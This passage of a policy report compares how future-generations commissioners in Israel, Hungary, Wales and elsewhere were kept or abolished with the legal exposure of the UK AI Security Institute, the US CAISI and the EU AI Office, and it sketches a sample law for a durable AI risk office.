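There are two reasons not to conclude that powers protect an office from abolition. Governments may give strong powers mainly to bodies they already intend to keep. Also, a regulator's powers usually bind companies, whereas Shoham's directly affected the politicians who could abolish his office. A minister may object less to a regulator ordering a water company to fix its pipes than to a commissioner delaying the budget.

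Among the seven offices, having weak powers did not reliably prevent closure. The OTA and the Sustainable Development Commission closed even though they could only inform and advise. New Zealand's commissioner and Finland's committee cannot give orders either, and both have lasted. The dilemma does apply to powers that let an unelected officer obstruct elected members, but it is a poor reason to deny an office information, staff or the right to take a polluter to court.

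Governments can also weaken an office without changing its powers. The Welsh commissioner's strongest power is to formally review a public body under section 20 of the Act, but accounting rules stop him from carrying money over between years to pay for these reviews. The Senedd committee called this unacceptable and suggested that the Senedd should eventually appoint and fund the commissioner, with the change in law complete by early 2029.

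This would make the commissioner less dependent on the ministers he reviews. Israel's history is a reason for caution, though, because parliament's own Speaker let the office lapse there.

### How far seven offices can settle the matter

Seven causes, each present or absent, can combine in 128 ways, but there are only seven offices to compare. The selection of cases is also a problem, because Israel and Hungary were included because their offices failed. The surviving offices are well known partly because they survived, and small advisory bodies that disappeared quietly are easy to miss.

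The causes also tend to occur together. In 2010 the Sustainable Development Commission faced a new government, high public debt and a review of nearly every public body, and no law protected it. Any one of these might have been enough to close it, or all four might have been needed. Hungary's new majority also had both the votes to remove the old protections and a plan to merge the ombudsmen.

The large studies have bigger samples than these seven offices provide, but they cover rather different bodies. Lewis left out purely advisory agencies, which would exclude something like the Israeli commission. Greasley and Hanretty included advisory bodies but left out Welsh ones, and they could not find reliable figures for staff and budgets. They also had to judge each body's main purpose themselves, and initially agreed on only 76 per cent of cases.

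With those limits, the evidence is strongest against two of the proposed causes, a wide remit and overlap with other bodies. Both are so common among the surviving offices that they can hardly explain removal by themselves. There is better evidence that offices were vulnerable when they depended on a decision that one person or one majority could withhold, as all four offices that closed or lost their independence did. But the offices in Wales and New Zealand also depend on such a decision, so this dependence helps explain how an office can end, not whether anyone will want to end it.

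The next Welsh appointment will test this. Wales has replaced a commissioner once, when Walker succeeded Sophie Howe in March 2023, but Labour was in power throughout. Walker's term ends in early 2030, shortly before the next Senedd election. Ministers from a party that did not create the office will then have to choose his successor, which Israel's Speaker never did.

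## Are today's government AI bodies exposed in the same way?

Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart have less legal protection than the offices in Israel and Hungary had, because neither Parliament nor Congress passed a law to create them. Either government could close its own body without a vote by legislators. So far the British institute has grown. The American one is still open, but in 2026 it lost two directors, and the president gave other agencies the leading role in testing the most powerful models. The European Union's AI Office can use much stronger powers, but the law gives those powers to the European Commission, which can reorganise the Office as it likes.

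| Body | Legal basis | Who can redirect it | Head | Resources | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None of its own; part of the science and technology department | Ministers | Two directors inside the department | About eight times the American budget, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, recently renamed | None of its own; part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) | The commerce secretary and the president | NIST's director, as acting head | $10 million a year | None; developers cooperate voluntarily |
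| EU AI Office | A Commission decision of January 2024, with tasks under the AI Act of 2024 | The Commission; changing the Act also takes the European Parliament and the member states | A director in the Commission's civil service | More than 125 staff in 2025 | The Commission can demand documents, test models, restrict them and fine developers |

### Keeping the office but changing its work

Israel's commission lapsed before the Knesset closed it, and Hungary merged its ombudsman into a larger body. A government can also leave an office open and change what it does. Suppose a public testing body publishes a report on every powerful new AI model, and the minister then tells it to publish only its reports on foreign companies and send those on domestic companies to her alone. The body may keep its budget and even hire more people, but the public would no longer see its findings on domestic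 models.

This kind of weakening is easy to miss. The testing body in the example would count as a survivor under the definition in Lewis's study of American agencies. The weakening also involves no vote and no vacancy that a journalist might notice.

A narrower mission can help an office with a small staff. But a change of mission weakens an office if it stops the office from publishing findings that the government or a large developer would rather keep quiet.

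### Two new names in Washington

The US Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute inside NIST after President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and that June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He also said the centre would keep commercial systems secure.

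Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, said the institute's core mission would continue under a new name. Carvao (2025) saw a shift of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation" and found Lutnick's language somewhat contradictory.

The second renaming came in 2026, after Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Terrill (2026) reports in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the federal government adopted the term, although some experts thought it more aspirational than accurate. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

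The centre's written tasks barely changed with its name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the parts of the 2025 list that SSTI reproduced almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre is still the main government contact for industry, makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models.

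Two of the centre's tasks fit badly with watching for long-term dangers. It must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. This limits a small staff to risks it can test, but the risks that most need an early warning are often those that nobody can demonstrate yet. The centre must also help to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments", so its staff may find it awkward to publish evidence that a foreign regulator could use against American companies.

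### What the American centre lost in 2026

In April 2026 the government hired a new director for the centre and fired him within days, according to an Associated Press investigation published by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In November the centre still had no permanent leader.

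Israel's commission stopped working when its commissioner left because it had no substitute. The American centre stayed open under an acting head, Raman. But Raman also runs the whole of NIST, and someone with a much larger job has little time to fight for one small division.

On 2 June, between the two departures, Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order on testing the most advanced models. The order puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency (CISA) in charge, and does not name the centre. The three bodies consult NIST's director and several White House officials.

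The three agencies had 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

For example, a company that plans to share a model with selected banks on 1 March could give government testers access on 30 January. If the testers found that the model could break into a power grid's control systems, they could warn the company and the grid's operators. But the order would not let them stop the release, and it expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval. Shoham had more power to delay a bill in the Knesset, because the law at least entitled him to reasonable time.

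The NSA soon wanted a wide role. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part. An intelligence agency may well be better than a standards institute at judging cyberattacks, and it already has staff who can handle secrets. But outsiders can see much less of its work. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

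The centre also published less. On 10 June, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. The original account relied on unnamed people. Two months later, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

The centre did not completely stop publishing. NIST lists its assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, six days after Hsiao's article. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models, or allowed exceptions. If the centre now reports publicly on Chinese models but not on American ones, its position is close to that of the testing body in the example.

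The most recent change is also the hardest to check. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials there could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. Both could happen. Because the arrangement is informal, Congress has no written order to examine, whereas Hungary's parliament at least wrote the commissioner's control over his deputies into law.

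ABC News calls the centre an independent division of the Commerce Department, but NIST's description of it includes no separate budget, fixed term for its director or right to publish.

The centre has some influential supporters, which Shoham's office largely lacked. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In October two senators, Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, urged the administration to require federal safety standards and independent testing, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Such allies make closure less likely, but they offer less protection against a change of mission, because a company may be content with a well-funded centre that tests its models and publishes nothing. The centre is most exposed to this kind of change, which has already begun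 and doesn't require a vote.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another body, the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists three other members: the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also names the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

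The Force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. If the period began with the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. Trump said the Force would keep America ahead in AI and protect the interests of all Americans. He did not say what powers it would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

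A week earlier, Trump had hosted AI executives at the White House and said they had signed a voluntary safety pact, under which they would largely police themselves. His administration has not said how it will check whether they do. He has also commissioned a report on AI risks from his science and technology advisers. At least three other groups are therefore working on the same subject as the centre: the NSA and its partners, the Force and the science advisers.

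These bodies could complement one another. The Force could, for instance, recommend giving the centre more staff or legal powers. But an official who wanted to close the centre could now say that other bodies were already doing its work, as Levin said of the Knesset's research centre.

The Force itself is most vulnerable to lapsing. Its members all have other demanding jobs, and nothing announced so far obliges them to continue after they deliver the report. Its influence depends on Trump's interest, and no law requires a later president to keep the Force.

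### *Trump v. Slaughter*

Until 2026, the obvious model for an independent American AI office was the kind of commission that regulates fields such as energy and labour relations. The president could dismiss members of these commissions only for a reason set out in law, usually "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court had accepted this arrangement in 1935 in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a case about the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law.

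Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without such a reason. On 29 June 2026 the Court sided with him by 6 votes to 3 and overruled the 1935 decision. As the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains, the majority reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president, so anyone who uses part of that power must answer to him, which means he can dismiss them at will.

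The FTC uses executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. More generally, the Court said that an agency uses such power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". Justice Sotomayor dissented, arguing that the Constitution has no provision on removal and that the majority had ignored a wider range of views among early Americans. She expected chaos in the lower courts over which other officials the ruling covered.

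An AI office that could order a company to hold back a model, or fine it for ignoring a safety rule, would almost certainly be acting against a private party, so the president could dismiss its head at any time. Requiring a company to hand over test results would probably also count as acting against a private party, though the Court did not include it among its examples. Congress can therefore give an office strong powers over developers, but it probably can't also protect the office's head from dismissal by the president.

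The position of a purely advisory office is less clear. Chief Justice Roberts acknowledged that some offices created by Congress may have no executive power, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. His examples were the federal courts and the Federal Reserve, neither of which is much like an office that writes reports for ministers. The Court declined to say where executive power ends.

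Congress would be safer creating an agency to advise itself. Roberts wrote that it may establish independent agencies to help with its own functions but "may not foist those agencies upon the President", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. The Office of Technology Assessment was one such agency. A new one could not enforce anything, because the Court held in *Bowsher v. Synar* in 1986 that an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. Congress could also stop funding it, as it did with the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

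The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court upheld Fed governors' protection from dismissal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI office would lack. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow and based on the administration's failure to let Lisa Cook argue her case.

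The ruling also weakens the requirement to appoint people from both parties, which Lewis had linked to longer survival. For most of the period he studied, presidents generally accepted that they could not dismiss the other party's commissioners at will. Now that they can, the survival rates he found may not predict how long such bodies will last.

According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress still has several ways to limit a president's influence. It can require the Senate to approve an agency's leaders. It can also require a minimum number of members to be present, or a large majority to agree, before a commission acts. For example, if a commission has three members from the president's party and two from the other, a four-vote rule would give the minority a say.

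Such rules may stop a president from using an agency, but they can't keep it working. If the Senate refuses to approve new members, or the president dismisses enough of the existing ones, the commission lacks the quorum it needs to act. The National Labor Relations Board lost its quorum this way after Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox in January 2025. An office meant to give warnings would lapse much as Israel's did.

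The government fired the American centre's director in April, before the *Slaughter* ruling, so the ruling did not cause the centre's problems. The Court left open whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers like the director, whom a department head appoints and supervises, from dismissal, but Congress had not tried to protect this one.

### Britain's institute

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It therefore has even less formal separation from ministers than the Sustainable Development Commission, which was outside the departments and still closed in 2011. Its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, can write to the prime minister, as they did publicly in November 2026 (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They have no legal term of office to protect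 them if he disliked the letter.

Britain renamed its institute four months before the United States did. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its title. He said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would no longer look at bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal uses of AI with the interior ministry. The narrower remit may have been an improvement for people mainly concerned with catastrophic risks, but those worried about unfair algorithms lost official support.

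The institute also continued to publish. One of its recent studies found that leading open models, which anyone can download, were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This suggests that controlling a few large companies may not be enough. A separate study, on how AI models persuade people, appeared in the journal *Science*.

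Government funding for the British institute has grown. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for the institute in October. The British and American bodies have almost equally weak legal positions, so the law can't explain why the British one has flourished while the American one has struggled. The most likely explanation is that successive British ministers wanted public testing. A later minister who didn't want it could redirect the institute as easily as Lutnick redirected the American body.

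The institute also depends on the companies it tests, because no British law requires a developer to hand over a model before release. It gets access through agreements such as its research partnership with Google DeepMind, and a company that disliked a published result could cooperate less next time. By contrast, Israel's and Hungary's commissioners had a legal right to information from the bodies they monitored, though those bodies sometimes ignored that right.

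The October announcement also created new bodies alongside the institute. An AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. A £70 million centre will use AI to look for weaknesses in important computer systems. The credits go to the lab, so they don't directly compromise the institute, but ministers may be less willing to see companies embarrassed when those companies are donating up to twice what the government is spending on the lab.

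The institute has also lost an important leader. Jade Leung, who helped establish it, was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She stayed on as vice-chair and became security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her departure was much gentler than those in Washington, and nothing suggests that ministers pushed her out.

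The institute is unlikely to close while its budget is rising, but a merger is more plausible. A minister who wanted to consolidate the new bodies could send its biological work to the lab and its cyber work to the other centre, then absorb the rest into the department. Each transfer might look sensible, but nobody would be left to examine risks that fall between those fields, such as an AI system escaping human control.

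### The EU AI Office

The EU's AI Act gives its regulators much more power over developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model and require its developer to reduce a serious risk. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Developers who refuse face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began on 2 August 2026. They don't include a general right to approve a model before release.

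These powers are hard to repeal. An amendment normally needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. No prime minister could assemble that support alone, whereas Hungary's could assemble the majority he needed in 2011. Even so, in November 2025, less than sixteen months after the AI Act came into force, the Commission proposed postponing some of its rules for high-risk systems.

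The Office is much less protected than the powers. The Act defines it as a function of the Commission and treats references to the Office as references to the Commission. It requires the Commission to entrust the work on general-purpose models to the Office, but does not limit the Commission's right to organise itself. The Commission could therefore rename the Office, split it or move its staff, as long as somebody still enforced the Act.

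The Office is more likely to have its mission quietly changed than to be closed. It both promotes and supervises European AI, and the Commission badly wants Europe to catch up with the United States and China. The Commission could move staff towards promotion and open few investigations without changing the Office's legal powers. Outsiders would find this hard to prove, because a regulator may also have few cases when companies obey the law.

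The Act's scientific panel of independent experts is meant to make such inaction more visible. If the panel suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk across the EU, it can send the AI Office a formal alert. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter but does not have to. This resembles the Hungarian deputy's right to propose an investigation, except that the Hungarian commissioner has to give parliament reasons for refusing.

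Panel members must be independent of AI developers, so they can speak more freely than the Office's own staff. But the Commission selects them for renewable terms of only two years, so a member who wants another term has some reason to avoid annoying it. The panel is also the part of the European system that could lapse most easily, because the Commission could stop the alerts without changing the Act if it was slow to fill the panel's seats.

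## How could an AI risk office be built to last?

An AI risk office is a public body that assesses severe dangers from advanced AI and warns or restrains governments and developers. A carefully written law could stop such an office from ending as Israel's commission did, with an empty post and no vote, and could make a merger like Hungary's harder to carry out quietly. But a parliament that wants to abolish the office can usually repeal the law, including its protections. Strong protections also have a drawback, because they keep bad offices open as well as good ones.

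### How far the two histories apply

The biggest difference is probably timing. Shoham and Fülöp spoke largely for people who could not vote. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a stronger American office, cites predictions by company heads and leading researchers that transformative AI will arrive within a few years. If they are right, a 40-year-old voter has a personal reason to want somebody to check whether AI could help build biological weapons or escape human control.

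An AI office might therefore find more supporters. *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill* (Holmes, 2026) cites Ada Lovelace Institute research that found 89 per cent public support for an independent AI regulator. But people who support a regulator in a poll may do nothing to bring one about. In 2023, Holmes, a member of the House of Lords, introduced a bill to create an AI authority and was still arguing for it three years later.

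An office for people born in 2080 has to outlast a dozen elections, but an AI office may have to outlast only one or two if the greatest danger from AI comes within five years. In that case, secure funding for those years matters more than a place in the constitution. Levin's objection to unelected interference is harder to answer, however, when an office speaks mainly for living people, who can elect politicians who take AI risks seriously.

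In other respects an AI office would have a harder time, because it would deal with companies that have far more money and expertise than it does, and with governments that fear falling behind other countries. In 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the American testing centre had apparently tested one of them days earlier, but that its results seem to have had little influence. The outcome depended mostly on a struggle among people close to the president, including the Treasury secretary and several business leaders.

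Secrecy would also cause more trouble for an AI office. Under the Knesset's 2001 law, a minister could refuse the commissioner information on security grounds. Shoham could avoid many such disputes because defence was not one of his fields, but an AI office could not. The Federation of American Scientists notes that some tests of AI models use nuclear weapons design data. Others require access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, which foreign spies would like to steal. If the office asked how easily someone could misuse a military model, the defence minister could refuse to answer on security grounds, and might well have a better case than an Israeli minister would have had.

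AI also changes much faster than pension funds or coastlines. Advice on a coastal law may still be useful after a year, but by then a developer may have replaced the model the office was testing.

### A sample law

Suppose a parliament passes a law with these seven clauses:

1. The head serves a single seven-year term and stays in office until a successor starts work. If the head leaves early, the deputy takes over at once.
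2. Parliament elects the next head before the term ends. If it misses that date, the auditor general, the president of the supreme court and the president of the academy of sciences choose one within 60 days.
3. The office may delay the release of an AI model once, for up to 30 days. After that, only a court can stop the release.
4. The office publishes its findings without a minister's permission. A minister who refuses its requests must publish the reasons within 30 days, or give them to a judge if they are secret.
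5. Parliament sets the budget for five years at a time. The old budget continues until parliament agrees on a new one.
6. Any body that absorbs the office takes over its powers and staff, and the head completes the term with the same independence.
7. The country promises by treaty to keep the office independent, and an international court can rule on complaints.

Keeping the head in office would have prevented Israel's vacancy in 2006. Israel's law provided for a substitute, but only if the Speaker named one. Hungary's 2011 Act has a better rule for the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights, because nobody has to make a decision when the post is empty. A deputy whom the Commissioner has already designated takes over, or the older of the two deputies if there is no designated one. However, the rule covers only the Commissioner, so it would not fill a vacancy in the post of deputy for future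 generations.

A head who stays on after the term ends may become cautious, because parliament could elect a replacement at any moment. The outside panel is a fallback that limits this period to 60 days. It would also have bypassed Dalia Itzik, who as Speaker of the Knesset never set up a panel to screen candidates. Hungary's deadlines for nominating a deputy have no such fallback.

The panel's membership is the weak point, because a government that has already put its supporters in charge of the court and the audit office would willingly miss the deadline. The United States could not copy this clause for an office with real power over companies, because its Constitution requires the president to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, the head of such an office.

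The 30-day limit replaces Israel's vague "reasonable time", so everyone knows in advance how long the office can delay a release. Under the sample law, if a developer plans to release a model on 1 March, the office can hold it back until 31 March and must then persuade a judge to extend the delay.

Political theorists have suggested much longer delays. Zwarthoed describes a proposal by Kristian Skagen Ekeli to let a third of legislators postpone a bill until the next election if they believe it would harm future generations. The same third could also demand a referendum, after a year or two of public debate. Such delays might suit a law on nuclear waste, but a two-year delay would amount to a ban on an AI model, because competitors would have overtaken it. Thirty days could also be too short if the tests take six weeks. A delay before release would not restrict a model that a company uses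 only inside its own laboratories.

Emerging Europe's *Who speaks for tomorrow?* attributes the Welsh commissioner's survival partly to the office advising rather than deciding, which is a reason to leave out the delaying power altogether. However, several purely advisory offices have closed, and this delay would annoy companies more than the members of parliament who could repeal the law.

The right to publish is a response to the Commissioner's office in Budapest taking a deputy's documents off its website in 2025. The right needs an exception for details that would help an attacker, and some ministers would probably try to apply it too broadly.

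The duty to explain refusals improves on Hungary's rule, under which the Commissioner can wait for the annual report. It also lets the office go to a judge, which Shoham could not do. It cannot guarantee a good explanation, since a minister could answer every request with the same sentence about national security, but the office could then show parliament those repeated answers.

If the old budget continues by default, the office stays open when parliament does nothing. The Office of Technology Assessment had no such default and closed when Congress stopped its funding. In the United States, drafters must also distinguish between authorisation, which permits spending, and appropriation, which provides the money. Congress could authorise $100 million a year for five years and still appropriate nothing. The Federation of American Scientists sensibly asks for both a five-year authorisation and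 an appropriation lasting several years.

The merger clause would have let Fülöp keep his right to act alone. It should also protect the staff for a fixed period, perhaps two years. Otherwise the new employer could take everyone on and dismiss half of them the next day, much as Máté Szabó dismissed 14 of Fülöp's colleagues. A later law could override the clause, but only explicitly, so opponents would know what they were voting on.

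The treaty follows the example of EU data-protection law, under which Hungary's dismissed data-protection commissioner received compensation but did not get his job back. The EU's AI Act already requires the national authorities that enforce it to act independently, but it does not require countries to keep a separate office that warns of severe risks. Governments would have to agree on that duty first.

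### Testing the law against three attacks

| Protection | Speaker leaves the post empty | Simple majority repeals the law | Two-thirds majority rewrites the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head stays on | Keeps the office working | Ends with the law | Majority can remove it |
| Outside panel | Fills the post | Ends with the law | Majority can replace its members |
| 30-day limit | No effect | Removes one argument for repeal | Removes one argument for abolition |
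| Publication and reasons | Lets the office publicise the problem | Lets the office warn voters before the vote | The same |
| Five-year budget | Keeps paying the staff | Ends with the law | Majority can cancel it |
| Merger clause | No effect | Forces an explicit vote to weaken the office | The same |
| Treaty | Allows a complaint abroad | Makes repeal more costly | The same, but slowly |

Suppose the head's term ends on 30 June 2034 and a hostile Speaker does nothing. The head stays in office after that date, and the panel chooses a successor by the end of August. The Speaker's only sure way to close the office is to persuade parliament to change the law.

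Requiring opponents to win a vote to close the office could have mattered in Israel, where Itzhaki's 2006 repeal bill never passed. Under the sample law, Itzik would have had to get that bill through the Knesset. She might have succeeded, but members would have had to vote publicly to close a working office.

In any country where a simple majority can repeal an ordinary statute, it can repeal the sample law. A clause requiring a year's notice before repeal would not help, because parliament could repeal that clause first. The treaty might make some members hesitate to repeal the law, especially if breaking the treaty led to fines. But a government can withdraw from a treaty, and some voters may approve.

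Drafters could put the office in the constitution or require two thirds of parliament to change its law, but Hungary has had two governments strong enough to get past either protection. The Polish research centre OSW writes in *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026) that a constitutional majority and high public trust let the new government reshape the state quickly. If such a government turned against an AI office, only the treaty would still bind it, and treaties work slowly, as Hungary's data-protection commissioner found.

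A two-thirds rule can create problems even when nobody attacks the office. Magyar's reforms often leave the final choice of office heads to two thirds of parliament. Portfolio.hu's *Valódi függetlenséget ígér a Tisza-kormány a közjogi intézményeknek* (2026) warns that this gives the person chosen political legitimacy in the short term, but may later let parties block appointments, force them into bargains or make the offices dependent on parties again. Keeping the old head in place until a successor is chosen can make blocking more likely, because a party that likes the current head gains by rejecting every successor. The outside panel is therefore worth having even in a country whose parliament wants the office to survive.

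### Proposals for AI offices

American proposals often start by establishing the existing testing centre in law. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* recommends permanent authorisation, adequate money and well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in June 2026, would write the centre's present work into law and provide $20 million, the most that a procedural rule allowed. It would also order a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST, the standards institute.

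The US House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, goes further. According to Transformer, it would authorise $100 million and have the centre license private auditors. Leading developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore the auditor's recommendations. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Most Democrats thought this part too broad, so the draft had little chance of passing in that Congress.

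Transformer argues that a law would make the centre harder to abolish and help it attract talent. The events of 2026 suggest that the law's provisions would matter more than its existence. A law that only listed the centre's tasks would not have protected Collin Burns, whom the White House removed as head in April, partly because it was hostile to his former employer, Anthropic. To stop the administration from halting the centre's reports, the law would also have needed to include a right to publish.

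The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a centre to make sure that warnings about AI risks reach the president. Its director would by law be the president's principal adviser on those risks, and could contribute to the President's Daily Brief and call emergency meetings of National Security Council committees. This access would reduce the danger that officials in between ignore or soften a warning. It would help much less if the president did not want to hear the warning, and the proposal does not give the director a fixed term. The centre would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run.

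ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* calls for an independent commission with far stronger powers. The campaign group would require licences to train large models and to run large data centres, and an expert board could order a company to shut a model down. Neither party could hold more than a bare majority of the seats, and commissioners would serve staggered terms to prevent a new president from replacing everyone at once. But since *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president could almost certainly dismiss the members of a licensing commission at will.

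Two other proposals could give companies a reason to keep an office running. A 2025 US Senate bill would bar developers from deploying advanced AI systems unless they complied with a Department of Energy testing programme, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a pause on advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has written rules and set up a process for reviewing models.

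Leaving the commissioner's post vacant caused Israel's government no difficulty, because bills could go ahead without a commissioner. If companies could not release models without the office's approval, a vacancy would cost them money, and they would press the government to fill it. Such a rule is probably the most useful idea in the American proposals for keeping an office running, though rich companies might campaign against the rule instead. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill would end once the agency was working, so it would help get the agency started but would not protect it afterwards.

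The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI's published framework describes how federal law would override state laws in much more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the system would depend. If Congress overrode state laws before settling those details, states could lose their own rules years before a federal office was ready to take over.

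In September 2026, speakers at an event in the UK Parliament called for AI licences and a legal basis for the AI Security Institute (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). That April, by contrast, the minister Kanishka Narayan had said in a written answer that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use, while the institute gathers evidence about risks (Parallel Parliament, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). Regulating at the point of use makes sense for a program that reads hospital scans, because a medical regulator can check it, but it works less well for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because that person will not ask a regulator for permission.

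Broader proposals for representing the long term rely less on a single officer. According to Harris's summary, John and MacAskill's *Longtermist Institutional Reform* proposes research institutes inside government, statements of each bill's effects on future generations, and a "futures assembly" of citizens. If a lottery chooses the members, no Speaker can close the assembly by declining to pick anyone, though an official still has to run the lottery. Zwarthoed warns that ordinary citizens may lack expertise and may not care about the future. Five of the eighteen members of a 2002 citizens' jury in Maryland on climate policy opposed joining the Kyoto Protocol.

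### The case against strong protection

In June 2026 Hungary's parliament abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office, as Magyar had promised before the election, according to HNonline's *„Súdruhovia, koniec.“ Péter Magyar plní predvolebný sľub, parlament zrušil úrad* (2026). Orbán's government had created the office to investigate foreign influence, and critics accused it of intimidating journalists and civil groups. Many people who regret the loss of Fülöp's independence were presumably pleased by the abolition, but a rule that made every watchdog permanent would have protected this office as well as his independence.

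An AI office could also come to serve the companies it supervises. ControlAI suggests funding its proposed regulator with fees from those companies, which is partly how the United States funds its medicines regulator. That would protect the regulator from a hostile budget committee, but its staff would depend on the industry for their salaries. People with the right skills also tend to come from AI companies and may hope to return to them. If the office became too friendly to developers, the clauses that protect its head would make the problem harder for a government to correct.

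A protected office can also become outdated. ControlAI's training licence would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations in total. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After four years, developers could build an equally capable model with about 6 × 10^23 operations, far below the threshold. ControlAI would let a board of experts change the threshold, which is better than fixing it in a law that takes two thirds of parliament to amend.

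Another danger is that nobody can hold the office to account. In July 2026 the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the AI Security Institute. On 7 September it complained to the institute's director that it had waited almost two months and that the institute had confirmed the request only that week (Business and Trade Committee, 2026). The delay may simply be due to a busy diary. But the institute belongs to a department whose minister answers to Parliament, and an office with no minister could keep MPs waiting even longer.

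One possible answer, which Zwarthoed discusses, is to put more effort into choosing the right person and less into supervising them later, as countries do with judges. This is reasonable for an office that gives advice, but less reassuring for one that can hold back a company's product, because even a careful panel can choose badly and the person it chose could stay for seven years. Parliament should at least be able to make the head attend hearings, publish accounts and answer questions. It can have these powers without being able to dismiss the head over an unwelcome report.

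### Review dates and overlapping bodies

A scheduled review can keep an office up to date without making it permanent. International IDEA's *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* recommends combining legal protection with a clear but flexible mandate and continuing review. Under the Federation of American Scientists' proposal for a centre, Congress's auditors would assess the centre after three years, and the National Academies would judge its scientific work.

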